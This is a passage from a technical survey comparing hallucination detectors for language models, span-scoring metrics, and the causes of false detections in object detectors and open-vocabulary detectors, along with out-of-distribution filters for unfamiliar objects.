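Access to hidden states helped mainly when the method also had labels. EigenScore has full access and needs five extra answers, but perplexity beat it on four of the six tasks with about a hundredth of the computation. Contrast-consistent search, which trains on hidden states without labels, averaged no more than 0.61 across all tasks in any of the four models. No method, including those left out of the table, averaged more than 0.66 on summaries.

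The SAPLMA probe takes 5 seconds per 100 answers, not counting the work of labelling its training data. In the small runs used to time the detectors, with at most 100 examples from each dataset, SAPLMA averaged 0.58, while SAR, a sampling method, averaged 0.85. Those tests had about 20 answers each, so the scores are noisy, but a probe trained on only 60 labelled answers may well be worse than no probe. On TruthfulQA, *PARALLAX* found that SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best with 250 labels. Someone with a few hundred labelled answers from the task at hand should probably train a probe, and someone with none could start with perplexity.

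Sampling takes more GPU time with larger models. *PARALLAX* estimates that with a 70B model, SelfCheckGPT's ten samples take about ten minutes of GPU time per question, while SAPLMA takes about a tenth of a second once the hidden states are available.

Semantic entropy did surprisingly badly. Kang and colleagues reported 0.80 on trivia with LLaMA-3 8B, but *OpenHalDet* reported 0.71 with the similar Llama 3.1 8B. On mathematics, *OpenHalDet* reported scores close to 0.5 with both Llama models.

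The reimplementation may be part of the reason. It used five samples instead of ten and a different entailment model. It also weights each sample by its overall probability, apparently without correcting for length. If two contradictory samples have log-probabilities of −5 and −10, their weights are 0.993 and 0.007, and the entropy is 0.04 nats, compared with 0.69 if they were weighted equally. On mathematics, the reimplementation also grouped whole worked solutions instead of final answers.

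### Why do the two comparisons disagree about RAGTruth?

The next table shows the two comparisons side by side. On TruthfulQA, both used Llama 3.3 70B. On RAGTruth, *PARALLAX* used the same 70B model, while the other comparison's figures are ranges over the four smaller models.

| Method | TruthfulQA, *PARALLAX* | TruthfulQA, *OpenHalDet* | RAGTruth, *PARALLAX* | RAGTruth, *OpenHalDet* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
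| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.70–0.78 |
| MIND | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.63–0.84 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.51–0.74 |
| PRISM | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.60–0.80 |
| EigenScore | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.53–0.56 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Token probability | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.62–0.74 |

Some of the gap arises because the papers tested different versions of methods under the same name. The original MIND took its labels from Wikipedia. *PARALLAX* trained its version on labels derived from the model's entropy, and *OpenHalDet* trained its version directly on correct and hallucinated answers. *OpenHalDet* also trained the semantic entropy probe on correctness labels, which the method was designed to avoid. These training differences probably explain most of the gap for these two methods on TruthfulQA.

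Two studies trained SAPLMA on labels, one with logistic regression on the last token and the other with a small neural network. Their results differed by 0.06 on TruthfulQA but by at least 0.24 on RAGTruth, so the difference in design doesn't explain the gap on RAGTruth. This is even clearer for token probability, which needs no training and leaves little room for different designs.

Who wrote the answers also matters. *PARALLAX* appears to have taken the answers stored in RAGTruth, which other models wrote, and run them through Llama 3.3 70B. In *OpenHalDet*, each model was scored on answers it had written itself. A model's token probabilities reflect its own uncertainty best when it wrote the text, so this difference could explain the gap in that row. The TruthfulQA scores, 0.51 on ready-made answers and 0.66 on the model's own, fit the same explanation.

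A trained probe should handle text from another model much better. Obeso and colleagues' probes lost little performance when one model processed another's answers, and *Grounding Probes* got good results on RAGTruth itself with a separate observer model. The near-chance probe scores in *PARALLAX* therefore remain unexplained, and its description of RAGTruth as unsolved seems too strong.

The labels could make the other study's scores too high. Human experts labelled RAGTruth's stored answers, but GPT-4o-mini labelled the new ones. If GPT-4o-mini tends to reject long answers, for example, a probe could score well by recognising length instead of hallucinations, because GPT-4o-mini labelled both the training and test answers. RAGTruth's labels mark words in the old answers, so it is also unclear what GPT-4o-mini used as a reference when it labelled the new ones. Inflated scores remain only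 a possibility until someone checks a sample of the new labels by hand.

Two smaller differences explain little of the gap. *OpenHalDet* reverses scores that rank answers the wrong way round on the test set, so an AUROC of 0.46 becomes 0.54. This helps weak methods a little but can't produce an AUROC of 0.78. Sample size can't explain the gap either. The 80/20 split in *PARALLAX* leaves 100 RAGTruth answers for the test, so a method that guesses would usually score between about 0.38 and 0.62, and one with a true AUROC of 0.75 would almost never score 0.46.

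Reversed scores are a problem for users, who have no labels with which to detect the reversal. Cherif compared six methods on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and three of them, including semantic entropy and a judge model, gave higher risk scores to correct answers than to hallucinated ones. The best method, which had the model evaluate its own answer, reached only 0.69.

### Scoring marked words

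The two comparisons score whole answers. Methods that mark individual words raise another problem, because people and programs can agree that a date is wrong but mark different parts of it. Belikova and Rykov scored one predicted span against character, word, entity and sentence labels, using the usual metric for each, and got scores from 0.27 to 1.00.

A hallucination detector's score depends on the metric and on whether the labels apply to characters or sentences. Suppose an answer wrongly says a film opened on "14 March 2004". A human annotator marks the whole date, but the detector marks only "2004", which is 4 of the 13 characters. An exact-match metric gives 0. Intersection over union, the overlap measure for boxes in images, gives 4/13, or 0.31, when applied to characters. Character-level F1 gives 0.47. If the labels apply to sentences, the annotator and the detector have marked the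 same sentence, so the score is 1.

Two other metrics were originally used to evaluate software that finds text in images. One program may draw a single box around a line of text while another draws a box around each word, so the metrics need to allow for split and merged boxes. Belikova and Rykov adapted both metrics by replacing box area with span length.

- The adapted DetEval accepts a one-to-one match if the prediction covers at least 80% of the marked span and at least 40% of the prediction lies inside that span. Several shorter predictions can reach the 80% together, but each then earns a credit of 0.8 instead of 1. In the film example the score is 0.
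- The adapted CLEval counts the marked characters that the predictions cover, and subtracts one for every extra piece. In the film example it gives 0.47, the same as character-level F1.

They also propose a metric called Span Coverage F1. A predicted span counts as correct if it lies entirely within a marked span, and a marked span counts as found if it contains at least one whole predicted span. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of predicted spans that are correct and the share of marked spans that are found. The film example scores a perfect 1, which they justify by treating the year as a more specific version of the same error.

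The experiment tested all six metrics on the English part of Mu-SHROOM, a multilingual test set in which several people marked hallucinations in the same answers. The English part has 154 examples and 1,665 sets of marks. When two people both marked something but disagreed, one person's marks lay inside the other's 22% of the time. The experiment treated one person's marks as the prediction and scored them against either the characters that a majority of the others had marked or every character that any of them had marked. A further test predicted just one character inside each marked span.

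| Metric | Against the majority | Against all marks | One character per span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Character F1 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Character IoU | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DetEval, adapted | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| CLEval, adapted | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Using everyone's marks instead of the majority's as the reference lowered five of the six scores. The adapted DetEval score fell by more than half because it requires predictions to cover most of the marked text. Span Coverage F1 rose because a wider reference contains more of the predictions. A detector can get a perfect Span Coverage F1 by marking just one character per error, so Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting it with a metric that measures overlap, such as character F1.

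The first column also roughly shows how well people agree. One person's marks had a character F1 of only 0.65 against the majority of the others, so a hallucination detector with a similar score on Mu-SHROOM may agree with the majority about as well as another annotator would. Kovács and colleagues' trained model scored higher on Wikipedia text, but the errors in that text were planted, so nobody could disagree about where they began and ended. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the model marks natural errors better than people do.

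## Why do object detectors report objects that are absent?

An object detector can report an absent object because the surroundings suggest that it should be there, as when Faster R-CNN detected a front wheel on a bicycle that had none. Some detectors that take a text prompt also have no good way to answer "none" when the prompt names only absent objects. Objects of unfamiliar classes also cause false boxes, and researchers have built special filters for them.

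### Missing bicycle parts

Kayhan and colleagues measured the first problem with DelftBikes, a set of 10,000 photographs of one bicycle each. Annotators labelled 22 parts of each bicycle as intact (60.5% of parts), damaged (6%), absent (19.5%) or occluded (14%). Even for an absent part, they drew a box where it would probably have been.

The researchers trained three object detectors on the intact and damaged parts in 8,000 of the photographs, then counted how many missing (absent or occluded) parts each model reported in the other 2,000. RetinaNet (a single-stage model) and YOLOv3 each reported about 20% of the missing parts with a box that had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the part's guessed position. Faster R-CNN reported 14%. An average photograph has about seven missing parts, so each model made one or two such false detections per bicycle. Counting boxes anywhere in the photograph raised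 the share to almost 80% for RetinaNet and YOLOv3 and 32% for Faster R-CNN.

These figures overstate how often the models report parts that are absent. About four in ten of the "missing" parts are occluded, and "occluded" includes parts that are only partly hidden. A saddle under a plastic bag counts as missing, although a model that reports it is arguably right.

Kayhan and colleagues had inspection in mind, where the two kinds of error have different costs. If the model overlooks a part, someone has to check the bicycle, but if it reports an absent part, a defective bicycle may reach a customer. Their verification score therefore combines the recall of present parts, Rᴾ, with the recall of missing parts, Rᴹ, which should be low:

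F = (1 + β²) × Rᴾ × (1 − Rᴹ) / (β² × (1 − Rᴹ) + Rᴾ)

They set β to 0.1, aiming to penalize a false part ten times as heavily as an overlooked one. A box needs an IoU of 0.5 to count as finding a present part, but only 0.1 to count as reporting a missing one. Faster R-CNN had a present recall of 0.83 and a missing recall of 0.28, so its score is 1.01 × 0.83 × 0.72 / (0.01 × 0.72 + 0.83) = 0.72. RetinaNet had a higher present recall (0.90) but also a higher missing recall (0.62), and scored 0.38. The two models had similar average precision.

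With β this small, the score is almost the same as 1 − Rᴹ, so the two recall figures are more informative. A model that found only half of the present parts and reported 10% of the missing ones would score 0.89, well above Faster R-CNN, but people would still have to check half of the sound parts.

### Expectation from context and position

DelftBikes can't be used to separate the effect of a part's usual position from the effect of the parts around it, because the bicycles all have a similar pose. The poses are so similar that the average positions and sizes of the 22 parts form a recognisable bicycle.

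*Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2022) tested context more directly by comparing three designs. R-CNN, a predecessor of Faster R-CNN, crops each candidate region from the image before the network processes it, so nothing outside the region can affect its label. Faster R-CNN crops later, from the feature map. Each number in that map depends on a wide area of the image, called its receptive field, so the region's features already contain information about its surroundings. YOLO does not crop regions. The region also contains some background, and *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) suggests that this background can interfere with the label too.

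Small networks of each design learned to tell pullovers from shirts in the top-left quarter of an image, with other clothes, shoes or bags in the remaining quarters. The table gives their accuracy.

| Other items in the image | Region cut from the image | Region cut from the feature map | No cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| Same items with each class as in training | 87.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
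| Items swapped between the classes | 87.9% | 1.8% | 0% |

The networks learned to use the surroundings because these predicted the class perfectly during training, while the garment itself gave only about 88% accuracy. This explains the seemingly absurd result in the last row.

Context also matters in photographs, though the effect is less extreme. With the objects in COCO photographs blacked out, R-CNN's accuracy fell to chance, about 1 in 80. Faster R-CNN stayed far above chance, and YOLO did 4.7% better with the object hidden than with the background hidden. Both models could still identify hidden traffic lights, but their accuracy on dogs fell by more than 70%. Not all of this accuracy came from the surroundings, because the black rectangles still showed each object's size, proportions and position.

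*Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors* (2021) adjusted an image until a model was confident that one location contained a chosen class. Objects that usually accompany that class also appeared in the image. The models seem to have learned which objects occur together and how they are usually arranged. For example, birds tended to appear to the right of people, which probably reflects the training photographs.

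An ordinary object detector combines evidence from the object and its surroundings in one confidence score, so strong context can make up for a missing object. Context can be useful when it is scored separately. *Seeing What Is Not There* (2017) trained a context model on images with the objects masked out, then compared its score for each region with an object detector's. A high context score and a low object score mark a place where an expected object is missing, such as a street corner without a kerb ramp.

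Unusual surroundings mainly make detectors overlook objects. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, moved single objects from COCO photographs onto new natural backgrounds and tested five object detectors. Overlooked objects increased by 90–227%, while false boxes fell by 33–61%. Part of the fall in false boxes comes from the study's design, since the chosen backgrounds had no detectable objects and so offered less to mislabel. The rise in overlooked objects is harder to attribute to the design. For the least typical combinations of object and scene, the share of objects with any well-placed candidate box, however low its confidence, fell by 22.5%, so lowering the confidence threshold would not recover all of the overlooked objects.

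The bicycle problem persists in newer models. Luo, Guo and colleagues (*MissingBench-Verified*, 2026) edited one essential part out of real photographs, such as a kettle's spout or an aircraft's tail fin, to make 452 pairs of images. They then gave the part's name to three open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever object a text prompt names, and used the highest confidence of any box for that part as the score.

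| Model | Reports the part in the original | Reports the part after its removal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 85.8% | 74.1% | 0.64 |
| YOLOE | 16.6% | 9.5% | 0.59 |
| Grounding DINO | 90.0% | 89.2% | 0.49 |

Three people answered a question about the same parts without knowing which images were edited, and were correct on 98% of the edited ones. Grounding DINO's scores hardly depended on whether the part was there. This may be a different failure from the one in DelftBikes, because a box anywhere in the image counted. A model that labels the rear wheel "front wheel" has misinterpreted the prompt, but hasn't necessarily predicted a wheel at the front.

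### How a dog becomes a tractor

*Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors* (Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf, 2026) describes an error that has little to do with context. Given a photograph of a golden retriever and the prompt "tractor", Grounding DINO confidently labelled the dog a tractor.

Their explanation starts from how the model combines text and image. Grounding DINO, GLIP and LLMDet use early fusion, which works roughly as follows.

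1. One encoder computes a vector for each token of the prompt, and another computes a vector for each region of the image.
2. In the fusion layers, each image region gets a match score for every prompt token. A softmax function converts these scores into attention weights, exp(s) / Σ exp(s), which always add up to 1. The layer then adds the token vectors to the region's vector in proportion to their weights.
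3. Later layers propose boxes around things that look like objects, and compare the features of each with the prompt to choose a label.

The error occurs because the weights must add up to 1. Suppose the dog's region has a match score of 4 for "dog" and −2 for "tractor". If the prompt contains both words, "tractor" gets a weight of 0.002. If "tractor" is the only word, it gets a weight of 1, however bad the match. The dog's vector then contains much of the "tractor" vector, so it matches "tractor" in the last step. Real layers compute several sets of weights at once, but each set must still add up to 1.

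According to Ruis and colleagues, training doesn't correct this because nearly every training image contains at least one of the named objects. The model only has to keep irrelevant words weaker than the right one, so it never learns what to do when none of the words is right.

Several observations fit the explanation that the model first finds objects and then labels them with whatever words are in the prompt. If the photograph shows grass, adding "grass" to the prompt usually removes the false "tractor" box, but adding more absent objects doesn't help. The meaning of the absent word hardly matters, since common and rare classes both produced an average of 2.3 false boxes per image. Images with more medium-sized and large objects also had more false boxes (a correlation of 0.34).

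Late-interaction models, such as OWLv2 and OV-DINO, keep the two encoders separate and compare their outputs only at the end. The dog's vector is therefore the same whatever the prompt says, and its similarity to "tractor" can be low. But these models handle complex descriptions poorly, such as "the dog to the left of the woman in red". Separate encoders also don't solve the problem with missing parts, as OWLv2's results on the edited photographs show.

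### The background false-positive rate

Ruis and colleagues measured the error on LVIS, an image collection with 1,203 classes in which the labels for each image include a list of classes that annotators have confirmed to be absent. They prompted each model with one class at a time and counted any box for an absent class as false. The background false-positive rate is the average number of these false boxes per prompt for an absent class, so it can exceed 1. LLMDet with the Swin-B image encoder had a rate of 2.4 at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

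They then raised the threshold until the rate of false boxes fell to a chosen value, dropped every box below that threshold, and computed average precision (AP) from the remaining boxes for the classes that were present. For the smaller LLMDet Swin-T, AP was 0.464 with no limit on false boxes and 0.045 at a rate of 0.01. Most of the real objects it can find have lower confidence than its most confident false boxes. For OV-DINO, a late-interaction model, AP fell only from 0.349 to 0.274. A limit of 0.01 is reasonable, since a camera that checks 10,000 empty frames a day would still produce about 100 false boxes.

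They also converted POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions for vision-language models about objects in COCO photographs. The object detector gets the prompt "dog" in place of the question "Is there a dog in the image?" If the right answer is yes, its boxes count towards AP, with COCO's boxes as the reference. If the answer is no, every box is a false positive.

Grounding DINO did much better on this test than on LVIS, with an AP of 0.293 compared with 0.037 at a false-positive rate of 0.01. The two collections use the same photographs, but Grounding DINO had trained on COCO, so it had learned when to reject COCO's classes. Errors in POPE's labels limit how strict the test can be. *DASH* found many of them, and if one in a hundred objects labeled absent is actually in the picture, even a perfect detector will have a measured false-positive rate of about 0.01.

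In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 4,400 forest images without people, some of which showed clothes or bags on the ground. They prompted the models with "person" and the names of five kinds of belongings, at a threshold of 0.25. GLIP reported about 21 people per image. Grounding DINO reported at least one person in 27% of the images, and OWLv2 reported none.

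OWLv2 may have achieved its perfect result simply because its confidence scores are lower. In Luo and colleagues' tests, its default threshold was 0.1, while Grounding DINO's was 0.35. A threshold of 0.25 could therefore also remove many correct detections of people. OWLv2's good AP on images with people doesn't rule this out, because AP doesn't use a confidence threshold.

When the prompt was "person" alone, Grounding DINO reported 3,977 people, and about three quarters of those boxes lay on belongings. Adding the names of the belongings to the prompt cut the total to 1,467, which fits the idea that the detector labels a jacket as a person when the prompt includes no better word for it. The added names didn't improve GLIP's results. Most of its false boxes were on bare forest, which neither prompt named.

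### What attention sinks do and what they cost

If the model lacks a "none of the above" option, one remedy is to add one to the prompt. Ruis and colleagues do this by appending tokens with no particular meaning, called attention sinks. The name comes from research on language models, where certain tokens receive attention that isn't useful elsewhere.

In the example above, suppose a sink has a match score of 1 with the dog's region. If the prompt contains "tractor" and the sink, "tractor" gets a weight of about 0.05 instead of 1. If it contains "dog" and the sink, "dog" still gets 0.95. A good sink therefore has to match each region better than a wrong word does but worse than a right one. The model treats sinks as ordinary classes, and the software discards any box labeled as a sink.

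The sinks need no training, but their starting vectors matter. Random vectors worked best for Grounding DINO, the average of all word vectors for GLIP, and the characters "[()]" for LLMDet. Ruis and colleagues could predict which choice would work on LVIS from a trial on 64 images. With LLMDet Swin-T, 24 sinks worked best, though most of the gain came from the first eight.

The table gives AP on LVIS at three background false-positive rates and with no limit.

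| Model | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMDet Swin-T | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.258 | 0.464 |
| LLMDet Swin-T with sinks | 0.223 | 0.326 | 0.400 | 0.448 |
| Grounding DINO Swin-T | 0.037 | 0.098 | 0.211 | 0.396 |
| Grounding DINO Swin-T with sinks | 0.073 | 0.152 | 0.256 | 0.359 |
| OV-DINO Swin-T (late interaction) | 0.274 | 0.316 | 0.336 | 0.349 |

With sinks, LLMDet's AP at the strictest rate rises fivefold to 0.223, but this is still only half its AP with no rate limit and lower than OV-DINO's. At rates of 0.05 or more, LLMDet with sinks is better than OV-DINO. Grounding DINO gains much less. Many of the remaining false boxes are ordinary confusions, such as a Labrador labelled as a cocker spaniel.

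The main drawback of sinks is that they also draw attention away from real objects that the model detects with low confidence. With no limit on false boxes, AP fell by 0.016 for LLMDet Swin-T and 0.037 for Grounding DINO, although it rose slightly for the larger LLMDet models. The loss was larger on the converted POPE test, where LLMDet Swin-T gained 0.025 with the false-box rate limited to 0.01 but lost 0.071 with no limit. Someone who only searches images known to contain the object should probably leave the sinks out.

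### Naming the objects that are present

A follow-up suggests that sinks address only part of the problem. In *The Cost of Omission*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted Grounding DINO-L with only eight of COCO's 80 classes. AP at an IoU of 0.5 on those eight classes was 16.2 points lower than when the prompt listed all 80. In one photograph, the model labelled a vase as a bowl because "vase" was no longer in the prompt.

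They then added names to the short prompt but didn't let the model use them as labels. Adding the names of other objects in the photograph recovered 12.4 points, while adding the same number of names of absent objects recovered 0.65. This agrees with what Ruis and colleagues saw when they added "grass".

The reason seems to involve both how much attention an object's name in the prompt receives and the direction in which the name moves the region's vector. An attention sink can take attention away from "bowl", but the word "vase" also moves the vector in a useful direction, so the two can have different effects even when they take the same share of attention. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the names of 587 objects from the prompt and measuring how the scores of competing labels changed. A calculation that used both the attention a name had received and the direction in which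 its removal moved the vector predicted the change better than attention alone. With Grounding DINO-L, that calculation had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual change.

Removing a name also had its largest effect in the decoder, where candidate boxes attend to the prompt shortly before the model labels them, and much less effect in earlier layers. Ruis and colleagues illustrated their explanation with attention in the first fusion layer, so they may have been right about the mechanism but looked too early in the network.

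Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called NoM, in which the image model CLIP suggests eight names for things in the picture. NoM drops any that are closely related to the user's own classes and adds the rest to the prompt, again without allowing them as labels. The table compares NoM with 24 sinks, using prompts of eight classes. "Mislabelled" is the number of unnamed objects per hundred that were labelled as one of those eight classes.

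| Prompt | Grounding DINO-L: AP | Mislabelled | LLMDet-L: AP | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight classes only | 44.3 | 52 | 51.2 | 58 |
| With sinks | 49.1 | 25 | 53.6 | 45 |
| With NoM | 52.2 | 11 | 56.9 | 25 |

The detector couldn't assign the sinks as labels in this comparison either, so their gain must come from changing the attention rather than from discarding boxes. NoM adds about 40 milliseconds to a run of roughly 550 milliseconds. It isn't useful when the prompt is already complete. With all 80 classes in the prompt, it lowered Grounding DINO-L's AP at an IoU of 0.5 by 2.3 points.

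The distinction between early fusion and late interaction is also not clear-cut. YOLO-World, which Ruis and colleagues count as a late-interaction model, changed its labels when Zhang and colleagues removed names from its prompt. Two other models that use text while processing the image, HDINO-T and OV-DEIM-S, performed no worse with short prompts. Early fusion makes the error possible, but its severity probably depends on how the model was trained.

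### Training a model to answer "none"

Ruis and colleagues doubt that training on examples of absent objects can solve the problem, because there are too many possible combinations of image and wrong word. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro was trained on many more of these examples than the original model and still reports absent objects.

Results are more encouraging for Meta's SAM 3, which outlines every instance of whatever a short phrase names. The model also uses early fusion, but it has a separate "presence token" that estimates whether the named thing is anywhere in the image (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025, *SAM 3*). The software multiplies this estimate by each candidate's score. A dog-shaped candidate might score 0.9 for "tractor", but if the presence estimate is 0.05, its final score is only 0.045.

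Training on hard negatives, which are phrases for absent things that the model is likely to wrongly detect, helped more than adding the presence token. Carion and colleagues scored the model's judgments of presence with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. People scored 0.94. The model scored 0.44 without hard negatives, 0.62 with five per image and 0.68 with thirty, and it located objects just as well. In a separate comparison, adding the presence token raised the coefficient from 0.77 to 0.82 but slightly lowered the location score.

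Lookalikes still cause errors. In an example from *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026), SAM 3 outlined a toy bird with edited-in tiger-like stripes when asked for a "toy tiger". An AI agent that zoomed in to check the result failed too. The presence estimate can also reject objects that are there. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that for camouflaged objects, one part of the model finds the right area, but a low presence score suppresses the detection.

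### Why average precision hides these errors

COCO and LVIS, the usual tests for these models, contain few images without any target. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that only 48 of the 5,000 images in COCO's validation set have no labelled object. Testers also usually prompt open-vocabulary detectors with all of COCO's classes, or large blocks of them, so the right name for a labelled object is often available to compete with the wrong ones. When a user types only "tractor", the prompt contains no other name that might fit the object better. The choice of prompt can also change which model scores best. LLMDet beat WeDetect with the full list, but WeDetect was ahead when the prompt had only eight classes.

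The formula also doesn't penalize false boxes that rank below every real object, such as the low-confidence invented dog in the earlier example. Even 1,000 such boxes wouldn't lower AP, including when all of them are above the user's confidence threshold.

AP also ranks each class separately, so a confidence of 0.5 can mean different things for tractors and dogs without affecting AP. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2021) found that the standard software for LVIS also lets scores in one class affect the results of another, and that just reordering the boxes could raise AP substantially. It proposes ranking the boxes of all classes in a single list, which rewards a model for having scores that are comparable across classes.

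Carion and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 and ignore every box with a confidence at or below it. Their score multiplies the accuracy of the remaining boxes, on images that contain the object, by the Matthews coefficient for predicting whether the object is present. The table compares this score on SA-Co Gold, a new test that includes many phrases for things that aren't in the image, with AP on COCO. Both are on a scale of 0 to 100.

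| Model | AP on COCO | Score on SA-Co Gold |
|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 38.2 | 16.9 |
| Grounding DINO Swin-T | 45.7 | 3.4 |
| LLMDet-L | 55.6 | 6.8 |
| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 55.7 |

SAM 3 has an advantage on SA-Co Gold because its training data came from the same process as the test, so comparing the other models is more informative. LLMDet-L scores far above OWLv2 and close to SAM 3 on COCO, but less than half as much as OWLv2 on SA-Co Gold. Not all of the difference comes from invented objects, since SA-Co Gold also has much rarer classes and uses a fixed threshold that penalises any model whose confidence scores tend to be low.

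## How can false detections of unfamiliar objects be reduced?

An open-vocabulary detector makes false detections when its prompt names nothing in the picture. An ordinary object detector takes no prompt, and its list of classes is fixed after training, so it makes false detections when the picture contains something that isn't on the list. For example, a model trained on driving scenes may have classes for cars and pedestrians but not horses. Given a picture of a horse, it should output nothing or a box marked "unknown", but it often labels the horse as a pedestrian.

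Researchers have tried two remedies. An out-of-distribution (OoD) filter scores each box after the object detector draws it, and rejects boxes that seem to contain an unfamiliar object. Fine-tuning changes the detector so that it draws fewer of these boxes.

### Why an unfamiliar object gets a familiar label

Faster R-CNN uses a softmax to turn raw scores (logits) into probabilities for its classes and for background. It has no output for "an object, but none of these". During training, the model learns to distinguish its classes from each other and from the background in the training photographs. If those photographs contained no camels, the model never learned to treat a camel as background, and it may label one a horse because a camel looks more like a horse than like grass. Many single-stage models score each class separately, so all the scores could be low at once, but training without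 camels doesn't teach them to score a camel low either.

Softmax probabilities also don't show how strong the evidence is. Suppose the logits for horse, cow and dog are 5, 3 and 2 for a picture of a horse, and 2, 0 and −1 for a picture of a camel. Ignoring the background class, the probability of "horse" is 0.84 for both pictures, because a softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

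Unfamiliar objects can also make the logits larger. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) points to batch normalisation, which subtracts the training average from each value and divides by the training standard deviation. If a value averages 2 in training with a standard deviation of 0.5, a 5 from an unfamiliar object becomes 6 after normalisation, far outside the usual range. Later layers pass such extreme values on, which can lead to a very confident wrong label.

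The background of an image also causes false detections. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) mapped which parts of an image contributed most to a YOLO model's false detections. Many false bird detections occurred in green scenes full of trees, and the vegetation contributed most to them. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to accept either a bird's features or its usual surroundings as sufficient evidence of a bird.

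### Filters that use the class scores

The simplest filter, maximum softmax probability (MSP), rejects a box if its highest class probability is low. It can't separate the horse from the camel in the example above, since both score 0.84.

The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as their differences:

E = −ln Σ exp(z)

The sum is over the logits z of the known classes. The horse has an energy of −5.17 and the camel −2.17, so a filter that rejects everything above −4 keeps the horse and removes the camel. The filter fails to remove unfamiliar objects that produce large logits, and the batch normalisation argument implies that some will.

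### Filters that use distances and ranges

Other filters compare the feature vector that the network computes for the region with stored information about the features of familiar objects. They do not use the class scores.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector z is from the average of the nearest class, allowing for how much the features normally vary:

d(z) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

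Here μ_c is the average vector for class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A deviation of 2 in the first feature gives a distance of 4/4 = 1, while the same deviation in the second gives 4/0.25 = 16. The formula works best if each class forms a single cloud of points, with the same shape across classes, which is doubtful for a class as varied as "chair".

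The nearest-neighbour filter (KNN) makes no assumption about shape. It stores the feature vectors of many training detections, scales them all to length 1, and measures the distance from the new vector to the k-th closest one:

r(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

If the three closest stored vectors are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 away, the score is 0.2 with k = 1 and 0.8 with k = 3. A larger k therefore stops one odd training example from making a camel look familiar. Wilson and colleagues used k = 100.

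Box abstraction monitors use ranges instead of distances. The "box" is a set of limits on the network's internal values, not the rectangle in the photograph. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes the basic version, in which the software records each neuron's lowest and highest values over the training data and flags an input if any neuron leaves its range.

A single box around all the training vectors usually also encloses values that no training object produced. Suppose horses have values of 0–1 on one neuron and 2–3 on another, while cars have 4–5 and 0–1. One box around both classes covers 0–5 and 0–3, so a camel at 2.5 and 1.5 falls inside it and is not rejected. The improved version first groups the training vectors into clusters and draws a box around each. With one box for horses and another for cars, the camel falls outside both. BAM, which Wu, He and others published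 in 2024, applies this method to object detectors.

*LoRA-BAM* (2025) uses such boxes to filter questions put to a language model. It widens each side of a box in proportion to how much the corresponding feature varies, by an amount set so that 95% of familiar calibration inputs pass. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) turns the boxes into a distance-based score, whereas a basic monitor gives only a yes or no.

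### Learning from artificial outliers

None of these filters needs examples of unfamiliar objects. Real examples could help, but nobody can collect examples of everything a camera might capture, and a filter trained on camels may miss penguins. Two well-known methods therefore create artificial examples.

*VOS* (2022), short for virtual outlier synthesis, generates outliers as feature vectors instead of images. During training, it estimates how the features of each known class are distributed, then samples outliers from the regions where that class is unlikely. An extra loss term trains the object detector to give these outliers a different uncertainty score from genuine objects. After training, the detector computes an energy score that is used to filter out unfamiliar objects. According to *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), VOS cut the FPR95 of object detectors by up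 to 9.36% compared with the best earlier method.

SAFE leaves the object detector unchanged and trains a small separate network.

1. The software adds faint noise to each training image, x′ = x + ε × sign(∇J). J is the object detector's loss, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and ε sets the strength. The noise changes each pixel in the direction that increases the loss.
2. For each detected object, it collects the features inside the box from four layers of the clean and noisy images. Each of these layers combines batch normalisation with a residual connection, a shortcut that adds an earlier layer's output to a later one. Wilson and colleagues chose them because they respond strongly to changes in the input.
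3. The small network learns to tell the clean objects from the noisy ones, and its output then serves as the risk score for new detections.

With PASCAL VOC (20 everyday object classes) as the familiar data and OpenImages photographs as the unfamiliar data, SAFE had an FPR95 of 20%, compared with 51% for VOS on the same type of network. Using all 60 convolutional layers instead of the four chosen ones raised SAFE's FPR95 to 27%. With COCO photographs as the unfamiliar data, both methods had an FPR95 of about 47%, and SAFE had a lower AUROC than VOS (0.80 against 0.89).

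### How the filters compare

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) tests these methods, except BAM, on a Faster R-CNN model and adds a new one, PLUM. The table gives FPR95, where lower is better. BDD100K is a collection of driving scenes.

| Filter | VOC, then COCO | VOC, then OpenImages | BDD100K, then COCO | BDD100K, then OpenImages |
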